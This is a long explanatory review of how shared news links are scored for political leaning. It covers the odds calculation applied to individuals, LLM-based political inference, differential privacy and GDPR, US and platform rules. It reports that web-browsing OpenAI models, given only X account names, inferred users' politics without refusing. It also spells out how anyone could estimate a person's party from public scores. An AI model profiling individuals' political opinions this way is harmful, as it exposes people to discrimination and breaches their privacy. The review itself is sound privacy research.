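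Averages can also mislead. Users near Die Linke, the party furthest to the left, and users near the AfD share many of the same articles from NachDenkSeiten, an alternative news site. The average position of these sharers is between the two parties, so a researcher who saw only a left–right average could conclude that the articles appeal to the centre, when they appeal to both ends. Looking at the spread of sharers as well as their average would prevent this mistake.

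### What Argentines share and what they believe

*Evaluating the Relationship Between News Source Sharing and Political Beliefs* (del Pozo, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether the outlets people share reveal their politics, using tweets from Argentina's 2019 presidential campaign. An earlier study had used people's tweets to identify 17,349 supporters of the centre-left coalition and 15,361 supporters of the centre-right one. Del Pozo and colleagues ran a correspondence analysis on how often users linked to each of 12 major outlets, then compared the result with the users' politics.

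The outlets formed two clear groups, with the centre-right newspapers Clarín and La Nación in one and the left-of-centre Página 12 in the other. Centre-right users shared mainly from the first group, but centre-left users shared from both.

Sharing reveals more about some people's politics than others'. Suppose the two camps are the same size, everyone on the centre-right shares Clarín, and half of the centre-left does too. Someone who shares Clarín then has only a 67% chance of being on the centre-right. But if nobody on the centre-right shares Página 12, anyone who does must be on the centre-left.

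Del Pozo and colleagues suggest that centre-left users share centre-right outlets because those outlets dominate the Argentine market. Their data support this, since Infobae, one of the country's three largest news sites, is in the same group as Clarín and La Nación even though the researchers describe it as centre-left. Outlets may fall into that group because they are widely read as much as because they lean right.

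Retweets identified users' political camps better than the outlets they shared. When the researchers built a network from retweets that contained no news links, its two largest communities closely matched the two camps. The users were still partisan, so the weakness was in using whole outlets to infer their politics.

The same team scored the articles themselves in *Analyzing User Ideologies and Shared News During the 2019 Argentinian Elections* (2024). For every sentence that mentioned a candidate, software judged whether the mention was positive, negative or neutral. The article's score was

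[(R₊ − R₋) − (L₊ − L₋)] / (all mentions)

where R₊ and R₋ are the positive and negative mentions of centre-right candidates, and L₊ and L₋ are those of centre-left ones. An article with one negative mention of a centre-right candidate, two positive mentions of centre-left candidates and three neutral mentions scores (−1 − 2)/6, or −0.5.

On this measure, users in both camps mostly shared articles that suited their politics, even when the articles came from outlets with different leanings. This matches Green and colleagues' results for the United States and suggests that a centre-left user who shares Clarín often picks the articles that help the centre-left.

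The measure is rough, however. The team checked it against 120 articles that people had read and classified. According to the model they fitted, an article with the most extreme centre-left score has only about a 58% chance of favouring the centre-left, and the equivalent figure for the centre-right is about 76%. If such errors were random, they would make sharing look less partisan than it is. The data also come only from tweets that mentioned the candidates during a campaign, when people are probably at their most partisan.

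### When people and platforms change

Audience scores can become outdated. DomainDemo's data end in April 2022, and its panel includes only accounts that had posted by March 2017, so it excludes anyone who joined Twitter later. Its scores pool eleven years of data, but Yang and colleagues also compiled monthly counts, which researchers can use to check whether an outlet's audience changed during that time.

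A change in who uses the platform can change an outlet's score even if the outlet and everybody's opinions stay the same. Suppose Twitter has 1,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing users, and 200 of the left-wing users and 50 of the right-wing users share the Ledger. Its score, which compares the two groups' sharing rates, is −0.6. If half of the left-wing users then leave, including 150 of the 200 who shared the Ledger, the score becomes −0.33. Comparing rates corrects for the number of users who leave, but not for differences between those who leave and those who stay.

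The platform's own software can have a similar effect. *Analyzing news engagement on Facebook* (2025) tracked the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with from 2017 to 2020. The gap widened in two shifts, which the researchers link to two major updates of the News Feed, the system that decides which posts users see. Engagement rose during the first shift and fell during the second. The timing can't prove that the updates caused the shifts, but it is a reason not to read every change in sharing as a change in opinion.

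Individual users' behaviour is also hard to predict over time. The forecasting study predicted how often each user would engage with seven categories of outlet over the next three months. Its best model was off by an average of 3.7 engagements per category, hardly better than the 3.9 from assuming that each user would repeat the previous three months. Across all seven categories, the model's error adds up to about 26 engagements, when the average user had only about 39 in total. Much of this error may come from people posting more or less news rather than switching sides, but links from a single quarter are still a weak basis for labelling someone.

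Researchers can no longer easily repeat the Twitter studies. The company, now called X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Yang and colleagues write that this and changes to the platform would make their work difficult to repeat. Gaisbauer and colleagues collected their German tweets in early April 2023, shortly before most academics lost free access.

Newer platforms are difficult to use as replacements. None of the large sets of audience scores covers Bluesky or Threads, and a platform that attracts mainly one side is hard to score. Suppose a platform has 9,500 left-wing users and 500 right-wing ones, and 1% of each side shares a site. The equal rates give the site a score of 0, based on 95 left-wing sharers and five right-wing ones. Chance could easily make the number of right-wing sharers three or seven instead, which would change the score to −0.25 or +0.17. The few right-wing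 users on such a platform may also differ from right-wing users elsewhere.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but only to study risks within the EU. It could support a new version of the German study more readily than a new DomainDemo. Gaisbauer and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether the law would make research on X possible again.

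They recommend data donation as an alternative, in which volunteers download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. Donated records from YouTube and TikTok also show what people watched, which public posts don't. But volunteers may differ from other users, and collecting enough records to score thousands of outlets would be far harder than downloading public tweets used to be.

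## What does sharing data reveal about the people who share?

An outlet's audience score compares how likely Republicans and Democrats are to share links to it. Anyone who has the score can also use it to estimate how likely a person who shared the outlet is to be a Republican. A public list of scores therefore lets anyone guess individuals' politics from what they share, even if those individuals never took part in the research.

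### Running the outlet score backwards

If a site has a DomainDemo score of P, Republicans are (1 + P)/(1 − P) times as likely as Democrats to share it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update odds with new evidence, the same number multiplies the odds that a sharer is a Republican:

odds after a share = odds before × (1 + P)/(1 − P)

If someone equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat shares a site at +0.2, only slightly to the right, the odds that they are a Republican rise to 1.2/0.8, or 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance. If the shares are independent, five such sites raise the odds to 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% chance. A single site would need a score of about +0.77 to have the same effect.

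| Sites shared | Chance of being a Republican, all sites at +0.1 | All at +0.2 | All at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 77% | 96% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The estimate also depends on the starting odds. In a population with two Democrats for every Republican, the odds are 3.8 to 1 (79%) that someone who shares the five sites at +0.2 is Republican.

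The sites a person has not shared also provide evidence of their party, though usually very little. If 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats share a site, sharing it doubles the odds that a person is a Republican, while not sharing it multiplies those odds by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.97.

A link to a large mainstream outlet also reveals little about the sharer's politics. If a user shares CNN, which scores −0.13, the chance that the user is a Republican falls from 50% to 43%. Eady and colleagues place users and outlets on one scale by inferring the positions of both at once. In *Online Appendix for “News Sharing on Social Media”*, Eady, Bonneau and colleagues report that the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN were among the outlets whose sharing depended least on politics.

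### Why the odds are too confident

Multiplying the odds treats every share as new evidence, but people often share several sites for the same reason. The Oklahoma City news site news9.com has a score of +0.30, so someone who shares one link to it has a 65% chance of being a Republican. Suppose someone shares five Oklahoma City sites with that score only because they live there. The other four links add no information after the first, so the chance should still be 65%, but multiplying the odds for all five gives 96%.

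The error grows with the number of sites. For someone who has shared 50 sites at −0.1 each, the formula gives odds of about 23,000 to 1 that they are a Democrat. Even if those odds were right for the voter file's label, the label matched people's party registration only 94% of the time.

A classifier trained on people whose politics are known can correct for much of this by learning that the fifth Oklahoma site adds no new information. Someone with only a public list of scores can't make that correction and will tend to be most overconfident about the people who share the most.

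### How well shared links identify individuals

Researchers often use an even simpler method, averaging the scores of the sites a user has linked to. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) did this for users with at least five posts linking to rated websites. It classified 74.6% of them as left-leaning, 18.2% as centrist and 7.2% as right-leaning. Only an average of exactly 0 counted as centrist, so a user at −0.01 was classified as left-leaning.

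An average like this can misclassify the political leaning of whole groups. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) scored links posted by members of partisan forums on Reddit, using the outlet scores of Bakshy and colleagues. As a group, members of a conservative forum who also took part in Change My View, a forum for people willing to hear opposing arguments, scored as left-leaning, probably because they shared more mainstream news. Of the 12 most visited outlets, eight had a left-leaning score and only Fox News had a right-leaning one.

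The most direct test is still Eady and colleagues' comparison with a 2016 survey. The positions estimated from shared links correlated at 0.71 with respondents' self-reported ideology. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 75% of people would fall on the same side of the midpoint on both. The real figure may be somewhat higher because people who share a lot of political news cluster towards the two ends.

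Shared links correctly indicate the political side of most people who share often, but far from all of them. No newer study appears to have tested shared links against what American users say about their own politics.

A method can misjudge many individual users and still describe large groups well, because the errors partly cancel out. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* assigned Twitter users to states using the locations in their profiles, then calculated each state's ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning users. It reports that sharing patterns signalled how states voted in 2020.

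### Inference from likes, comments and profiles

Researchers have tested other digital traces more than shared links. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict traits including religion and drug use. Their model distinguished Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases".

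That figure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen Republican as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democrat, which is an easier task than classifying one person. If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves, it corresponds to classifying about 77% of people correctly.

Kosinski told the University of Cambridge that the results should apply to a wider range of online behaviour. That seems plausible for news, but not every preference is political. In *What's Not to Like?*, Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022) found only limited polarisation in the lifestyle pages people liked on Facebook.

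Language models have made this kind of inference much easier because they need no training data from the platform. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* tested GPT-4o on nearly 2,000 Reddit users who were active in a Republican or a Democratic forum. For each user, the researchers collected up to 100 recent comments and combined those from the same forum into one text. GPT-4o then guessed the user's party from each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

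On forums that weren't about politics, guesses about a user's political leaning from a single text were poor, with an F1 of 0.61 compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Taking a majority vote over each user's highest-confidence texts raised the F1 to 0.80, close to the 0.83 for texts from political forums. Texts from non-political forums can reveal political leaning partly because some cultural references, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla, have become political. The result held when the researchers used software to remove text that might still have been openly political.

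The same method reached only 0.69 on non-political texts from Debate.org, where users had stated their party. The score was probably lower than on Reddit because the Reddit users, chosen from party forums, were easier to classify. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

Models that can browse the web can collect a user's posts themselves. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models only the account names of 1,384 X users who had answered a survey in 2018. Neither model refused, but politics was the trait they inferred least accurately. GPT-4o chose the right one of three political categories more than half the time, and o3 did not.

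Alizadeh and colleagues call accuracy above 50% substantially better than chance, but this is doubtful for political leaning. They merged "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into one category. If most respondents belonged to it, always guessing that category would also have been right more than half the time.

In a separate test, the models also guessed the politics of suspended accounts from only a name and a picture. Someone who relied on such a guess would have no sign that it was based on so little information.

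These three studies measure what Likes, text and profiles reveal, and none of them used shared news. An observer could combine any of these kinds of data with a list of shared links.

### Exposure through other people

Staying silent offers limited protection, because a person's contacts also provide evidence about them. For *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) collected the posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 accounts each user mentioned most, then estimated how often an ideal algorithm could predict a user's next word.

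The limit on accuracy was about 53% using a user's own earlier posts, and the posts of eight or nine contacts were enough to match it. The researchers extrapolated to many more contacts and estimated a limit of 61% from contacts alone and 64% with the user's own posts added. They base their claim that 95% of the achievable accuracy is available without any data from the person on the ratio of these two estimates.

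The 95% overstates how much friends reveal. When the researchers replaced a user's real contacts with random users, the limit on accuracy in predicting the user's next word was still 51%, because much of that predictability comes from ordinary English and the day's news. Real contacts added only about ten percentage points. The researchers also tested predictions of words, not party. Bagrow and colleagues found each user's contacts from the user's own posts, so someone who had never joined Twitter would be exposed only if the company learned of their contacts another way, such as from an uploaded address book.

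For politics, homophily gives a more direct estimate. Bakshy and colleagues found that, on average, 23% of a person's friends are on the opposite side, so a friend is about 3.3 times as likely to be on the same side as on the opposite one. If someone posts nothing but has three conservative friends and one liberal friend, the liberal cancels out one conservative, and the other two conservatives give odds of about 11 to 1, or 92%, that this person is a conservative. This again assumes that each friend is independent evidence, which isn't true of friends who all met at the same church or university.

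In the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's interview *Brendan Nyhan*, the political scientist says Facebook estimated how liberal or conservative its users were, and did the same for the people, pages and groups they were connected to. He thought the estimates for users were very good, as far as the researchers could check them.

### Who uses these inferences

Marketers use shared links to describe groups of people. SparkToro, a company that sells audience research, labels news sites from left to right and looks up which ones a chosen audience shares. It counts each person once per site, however often they link to it. DomainDemo counts people the same way, but uses the counts to learn about the site instead of the audience.

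Facebook has gone further and assigned political labels to individual users. In 2019, the Pew Research Center reported on a survey of American users who had looked up the categories Facebook had assigned them for advertisers. Facebook had given 51% of them a political label. Of those, 73% said the label described them very or somewhat accurately, and 27% said it did not. The five-group scale that Facebook later released to researchers came from a similar internal estimate. *Analyzing news engagement on Facebook* reports that this estimate was based on Barberá's model.

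The best-known misuse of such data involved Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for US Republican campaigns. A few hundred thousand Facebook users installed a personality-quiz app, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the firm might have obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app.

The firm claimed it could work out voters' personalities and tailor advertising to them, but there is no good evidence that this changed an election. After an investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and common technology, and that some of its own staff doubted its leaders' claims. People's privacy was harmed whether or not the advertising worked.

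It is also unclear how effective political targeting is in general. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a study of how about 4,000 party-linked advertisers targeted ads on Facebook and Instagram, and add that the effect of this targeting on voters remains unknown.

Governments can look at what people share without calculating a political leaning from it. In June 2025, the US State Department announced that it would require applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public so that officials could screen them. An official who reads a profile sees the articles the applicant shared and has to guess whether the applicant agrees with them. There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a government or an employer penalised someone because of a leaning calculated from shared news.

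Error rates that hardly matter in advertising would matter a great deal if employers used these methods to identify workers' politics. Suppose a method correctly classifies 80% of Republicans and 80% of everyone else, and an employer uses it to find the Republicans among 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are Republican. It would flag 40 of the Republicans and 190 of the other 950 employees, so more than four in five of those flagged would not be Republicans.

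### Aggregation and access agreements

Researchers who match accounts to voter files hold some of the most revealing data, because they can attach a name and an address to the links a person has shared. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) acknowledges that users may not expect anyone to link their accounts to their voter records. Its researchers matched only public accounts, kept personal details on secure servers with restricted access, and published only aggregated results.

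Yang and colleagues use similar protections for DomainDemo. Anyone can download the outlet scores, but researchers who want the tables of sharers by age, race, party or state must apply and sign a data use agreement. The tables leave out sites with fewer than 50 sharers and give no location more precise than a state. The counts are exact, so the dataset is far more useful for small sites than one with added noise.

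Exact counts can reveal a person's party. Suppose a table shows that only one person in Wyoming shared a particular site, and that this person is a Republican. A neighbour who had seen that person post the link would now know his or her party. Comparing two tables can also reveal someone's party. If a table of running totals shows 20 Republicans among a site's 50 sharers one month and 21 among 51 the next, the new sharer is a Republican. An agreement can forbid researchers to look for such cases, but they could still find them.

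These measures protect people in the dataset, but someone with the list of outlet scores can still apply the odds calculation to any public account, whether or not its owner was in the panel.

Platforms can also hide the behaviour itself. In 2024, X stopped showing users who had liked other people's posts, partly so that people could like controversial posts without embarrassment. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found that users did not engage with such posts more after the change. The change hides likes from other users, but X still has the data. Hiding shares in the same way would defeat their purpose.

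### What Facebook's noise does to the scores

Facebook's dataset of shared web addresses uses differential privacy, which avoids the risk that comes with exact counts. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains how Facebook first chose which articles to include. It added random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 5 to each article's number of public shares, and included the article if the result was above 100.

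An article with 100 shares had a 50% chance of being included in the data, one with 99 shares had a 41% chance, and one with 90 had a 7% chance. Because a single share changes the chance so little, an article's presence in the data can't prove that a particular person shared it.

Facebook then added noise to the counts of views, clicks, shares and other actions in each group of users. The noise is designed to hide single actions, which Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* calls action-level protection. It also partly protects a person's whole record, but less so for people with many actions.

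Suppose 100 people in Facebook's five political groups share an article, and Facebook adds noise to each count:

| Group | True shares | Noise | Published shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal (−2) | 40 | −10 | 30 |
| Liberal (−1) | 30 | +5 | 35 |
| Moderate (0) | 15 | −12 | 3 |
| Conservative (+1) | 10 | +15 | 25 |
| Very conservative (+2) | 5 | +20 | 25 |

The article's true average is −0.90, clearly liberal, but the published counts give −0.17. With 100 times as many shares and the same noise, the published average would be −0.89.

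*Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to work out how popular an article must be for its average to be reliable. In *Cracking the Privacy Code* (Robinson, 2023), an interview about the research, Buntain says that noise might swamp the signal for "the vast majority of the dataset", which then contained 63.5 million links. Buntain had hoped that such a large dataset would finally allow single articles to be scored, but the noise largely limits this to popular ones.

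Noise affects outlet scores much less than article scores, because noise in different articles partly cancels out. If an outlet has 10,000 articles with 100 shares each, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 15, the noise in the total of a million shares has a standard deviation of only 1,500. Buntain and colleagues' outlet scores correlated at more than 0.87 with earlier measures. The outlets' viewers appeared more moderate than the people who shared or liked their articles.

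Popular sites also account for most of what people see. *Analyzing news engagement on Facebook* started from the 2,629 most viewed domains, which made up about 1% of the total but received more than 77% of views and 80% of clicks. It left out less popular domains because the noise would have overwhelmed much of their data. The protection therefore has little effect on studies of large outlets but seriously limits studies of small ones, such as local papers or new false-news sites.

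Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that noise can also distort comparisons, making a relationship between variables look weaker or stronger than it is or even reversing its sign. They developed corrections that remove this bias from averages and linear regressions, but the corrected results are less precise than results from exact data.

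King and Persily, who negotiated the release, write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected aggregation, vetting of researchers and audits to be enough. Facebook took a stricter view of its legal duties after paying a five-billion-dollar fine over Cambridge Analytica, and the release took twenty months when it should have taken two.

Researchers still use the data for widely shared articles. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) analysed 130,448 of these articles and found that shares predict views less well when an article's audience is intensely partisan.

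## What do the law and platform rules allow?

Suppose a company collects public posts that link to news articles and estimates each poster's political leaning. It publishes audience scores for the articles, keeps the individual estimates and uses them to target advertising. In the European Union, the company can usually publish the scores, but it very likely can't estimate people's leanings without their explicit consent. In the United States, most of this is legal. X, where much of the data would come from, bans developers from making the individual estimates.

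| Step | EU law | US law | X's developer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect public links with usernames | Needs a legal basis; stricter rules apply if the links reveal politics | Generally allowed | Allowed for uses X approves |
| Estimate and keep each person's leaning | Banned without explicit consent or another exception | Generally allowed | Banned |
| Publish article scores | Allowed if they identify nobody | Allowed | Allowed if the analysis stores no personal data |
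| Target ads by leaning | Banned on most platforms, even with consent | Generally allowed | Banned outside X |

### Does an estimate reveal a political opinion?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and a username can be enough to identify someone. It applies to companies in the EU and to companies elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. It generally doesn't cover American researchers who study American voters.

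Any use of personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent. Article 9 also bans processing special category data, which includes data revealing political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The three most relevant here are explicit consent, data that a person has "manifestly made public", and research or statistics under a specific law.

Few users state their politics, but a 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes it difficult for a company to argue that its estimates therefore reveal nothing. The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, concerned a Lithuanian law under which officials' declarations of private interests were published online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so readers could work out an official's sexual orientation. The court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly.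 The law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* that the same reasoning applies to political views.

The second ruling, from 2023, concerned Meta, which collected data on its users' visits to other websites. The court held that such data can fall under Article 9 if the website relates to a protected category, as a political party's website does. The law firm Fieldfisher notes that neither the purpose of the processing nor the accuracy of the data matters. A company therefore can't defend its estimates by pointing out that many are wrong. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set.

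### The Austrian Post affair

The closest real case to keeping an estimated leaning for each person involves Austria's postal service, which also sells addresses to advertisers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, describes how it worked:

1. From 2017, polling firms asked people anonymously about their interest in election advertising, and about their age, education, income and place of residence.
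2. The Post used these characteristics to define marketing groups. From the polls and regional election results, it calculated how likely each group was to be interested in advertising from each of five parties.
3. It assigned named people to the groups and gave each person the group's values, which ran from "very low" to "very high".

The Post sold these "party affinities" to political parties, among others. It had not asked for the consent of the people they described.

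The Post argued that the values described anonymous groups, much as an analysis of election results does. The court replied that the Post had attached figures to named people, which an election analysis doesn't do. The Post also argued that data can't reveal a person's opinion unless that person has done something to express it. The court disagreed because Article 9 is meant to prevent discrimination, and people can be discriminated against for opinions that others only presume they hold.

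Finally, the Post objected that only some combinations of values indicated a preference. The court answered that rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is also a political attitude. By that reasoning, a sharing-based estimate of 0 is as sensitive as one of +1.

A company that estimates leanings from shared links would be in a weaker position than the Post, because its estimates are based on what each person actually did.

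The fine took almost seven years to settle. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, summarises the original finding from February 2019 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019). The Austrian authority fined the Post €18 million that October. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, a lower court threw out the fine, had to reconsider it after an appeal, and set it at €16 million in 2024. The highest administrative court reduced it to €13 million in June 2026. The Post had profiled about 2.2 million people, so the fine comes to about €6 per person, although part of the case concerned the use of parcel data for marketing.

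The Post had checked whether the profiles were legal. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), the Post's data protection staff wrongly concluded that the affinities were not personal data, and so never considered Article 9. The court still found gross negligence, but it counted the check in the Post's favour when setting the fine.

People who dislike their estimated political leaning can't always get compensation. Constangy's *European Court of Justice rules on compensation and right to access* describes the claim of a man who was offended by the political affinity the Post had assigned him. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a claimant must show some damage beyond the breach of the GDPR itself, though it need not be serious.

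### Links and article scores

The law is less clear on whether a list of shared links is special category data before anyone has analysed it. In a related case, Austria's Supreme Court accepted that data don't fall under Article 9 just because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted that reasoning and added that indirect hints are enough for Article 9 to apply if an average, objective outsider could recognise the opinion from them.

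A single link to CNN would probably fail this test because it reveals so little about the sharer's politics, but ten links to strongly partisan sites might pass. The Austrian courts also did not decide whether it is illegal to collect harmless data in order to infer political opinions, as a company would be doing if it gathered links to score the people who shared them.

Article scores are easier to defend. The Supreme Court distinguished a statement about a group from one that marks an individual as a member of it. It said statistics are not personal data if nobody can trace them back to individuals, which depends partly on the size of the group. An article with only one sharer fails this test, because its score is that person's estimated leaning. Requiring at least 50 sharers, as DomainDemo does, would prevent most such cases.

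However, making the score anonymous doesn't make the individual estimates used to calculate it legal. It would be safer to recruit volunteers who explicitly agree to state their politics and let the company collect the links they share. The company could then score articles without estimating anyone else's leaning, but it would have far fewer sharers per article.

### Public posts still have protection

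The company's best argument is probably that people chose to post the links publicly. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that clicks on "Like" and "Share" buttons count as manifestly public only if users have explicitly chosen beforehand to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people, for example through their settings.

Someone who writes "I'm voting Green" from an open account has probably met that condition. Someone who only shares ten articles has not published the conclusion that a company draws from them. A 2024 CJEU ruling makes it less convincing to argue that the company may draw this conclusion because anyone could do so from public information. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. The court does not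 appear to have ruled on estimates from publicly shared news, but the exception probably doesn't cover them.

Regulators have punished a research project that classified Twitter users by their politics. In 2018, EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian organisation that studies disinformation, analysed tweets about the Benalla affair, a French scandal involving an aide to President Macron. *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), from Belgium's data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données), reports its inspectors' findings that the study used data on 55,000 accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four communities, including one around the left-wing party La France insoumise.

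The organisation and one of its volunteers also published spreadsheets of the raw data, including users' biographies, online to answer critics who doubted the study's integrity. The French regulator received more than 240 complaints and enquiries. The inspectors found that the organisation had no privacy policy, had not assessed the risks beforehand and had not replaced names with codes.

Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists a fine of €2,700 for the organisation and a separate fine of €1,200 for the researcher. Both entries cite Article 9, among other provisions. The Belgian technology magazine Computable quotes the authority as saying that the GDPR still protects personal data that are publicly available on social networks. The sums are small, but the fine on an individual is relevant to researchers who publish labelled accounts so that others can check their work.

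### What researchers may do

The GDPR's research exception applies only if an EU or national law permits the processing and sets safeguards. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows researchers to process special category data without consent if the interest in the research substantially outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The researchers must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows.

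A study that places German users on a political map could therefore be lawful without their consent. Privately funded research can qualify too, but calling a commercial profile "research" wouldn't be enough. Under the GDPR's preamble, statistical results must be aggregate data, and nobody may use them, or the underlying personal data, for decisions about a particular person. An article score fits these conditions fairly well, but they rule out storing each user's leaning to target advertising.

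### Would the Digital Omnibus change this?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft leaked beforehand would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal sensitive information, which would have excluded most estimates based on sharing. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

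The published version included a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special category data that remain in AI systems when removing them would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the exception would weaken protection for both inferred data and data that people state themselves. The exception would hardly have helped the company in the example, because it covered sensitive data that end up in a system incidentally, and the company produces its estimates on purpose.

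EU member states have since cut the proposal back. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a revised draft from February, removed the Commission's new definitions of personal data and scientific research, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that regulators had objected to the first definition because it defined personal data by what they are not.

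By June 2026 the member states had also dropped Article 9(2)(k), according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an opinion piece that regretted the decision. Their version would not remove estimated political leanings from Article 9. The European Parliament must still agree to any final text.

### Advertising in the EU

Even with consent, the company would have trouble using its estimates for advertising. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special category data. The ban has no exception for consent and covers commercial as well as political advertisements. It doesn't apply to small platforms or to websites that don't host users' content.

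In 2023 the European Commission ran ads on X promoting a proposed law to people in the Netherlands, excluding those interested in certain politicians and parties. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, reprimanded the Commission in December 2024 for unlawfully processing political opinions. No one had asked the users which party they supported, but their interests were enough for this finding, as shared articles would be if an advertiser used them.

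Political advertising has had stricter rules since October 2025, when Regulation 2024/900 came into application. An advertiser may use personal data to target political advertisements online only under three conditions:

- The organisation responsible for the data collected them from the person directly.
- The person explicitly consented to their use for political advertising in particular.
- The targeting doesn't involve profiling with special category data.

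The company in the example would fail all three. It would also struggle to place the advertisements, because Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in response to the regulation. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Parties can still post without paying, and the platforms' software then determines who sees the posts.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Firms such as TargetSmart openly sell estimates of how American voters lean, and a company could usually sell estimates based on public posts too.

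About twenty states have general privacy laws, but these give little specific protection to political opinions. Their lists of sensitive data typically include religion, health and sexual orientation but leave out political opinions. California's list includes union membership and philosophical beliefs, but not party affiliation.

California treats inferences about people's preferences and attitudes as personal information. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see the inferences a business has made about them, even if the business drew them from public sources. A Californian could therefore ask a company to show its estimate of their political leaning, if the company is large enough for the law to apply. Since August 2026, the state's Delete Act has also required data brokers to process deletion requests made through a single state website. The law exempts some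 information that people have made public themselves, so it is less clear whether a broker would have to delete the shared links on which the estimate is based.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has applied this power to political inferences at least once. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics, a location-data company, of selling sensitive information derived from people's movements, including information about their political activities. The case, which ended in a settlement, concerned phone location data collected without proper consent, so it doesn't establish that inferring someone's politics from public posts is unfair. The commission could more easily pursue a company that promised not to make such inferences and then made them, because that would be deception.

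Some laws restrict what employers and federal agencies may do with an estimate of a person's political leaning. The District of Columbia bars employers from discriminating by political affiliation, but no federal law bars private employers in general from doing so. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. The Act doesn't protect most foreign visa applicants, whose social media profiles the State Department now screens.

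### Platform rules

A platform can forbid people who need its data from doing things that the law allows. Meta mainly limits who gets access. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can apply to use its Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. They do much of their analysis in an environment that Meta controls. A company that wants to sell user profiles wouldn't qualify. To use Meta's dataset of shared web addresses, researchers also sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

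X's terms are more explicit. In its *Restricted Use Cases*, X tells developers to "never derive or infer, or store derived or inferred, information" about a user's political affiliation or beliefs, and prohibits "individual profiling". Its developer agreement, updated in October (X, 2025), also prohibits anyone from using X's content, or analysis based on it, to target advertising outside X.

These rules would also make it hard to build a new DomainDemo. X restricts matching accounts to people's records elsewhere. Without a user's consent, developers may base a match only on public data or information the user gave them directly, and X advises against any match that would surprise the user. Looking someone up in a public voter list might be acceptable, but buying a commercial file with estimated party affiliations is more doubtful. In either case, storing a party for each account would break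 the ban on political information.

X does allow aggregate analysis that stores no usernames or other personal data. Its page on restricted uses says such analysis "is permitted" if it complies with the law and X's other terms, but a shorter guide says only that it "may be allowed for research purposes". Neither page explains whether a developer may briefly estimate each user's leaning and delete it after calculating an article's score. Read literally, the rule forbids this too, because it bans deriving the information as well as storing it.

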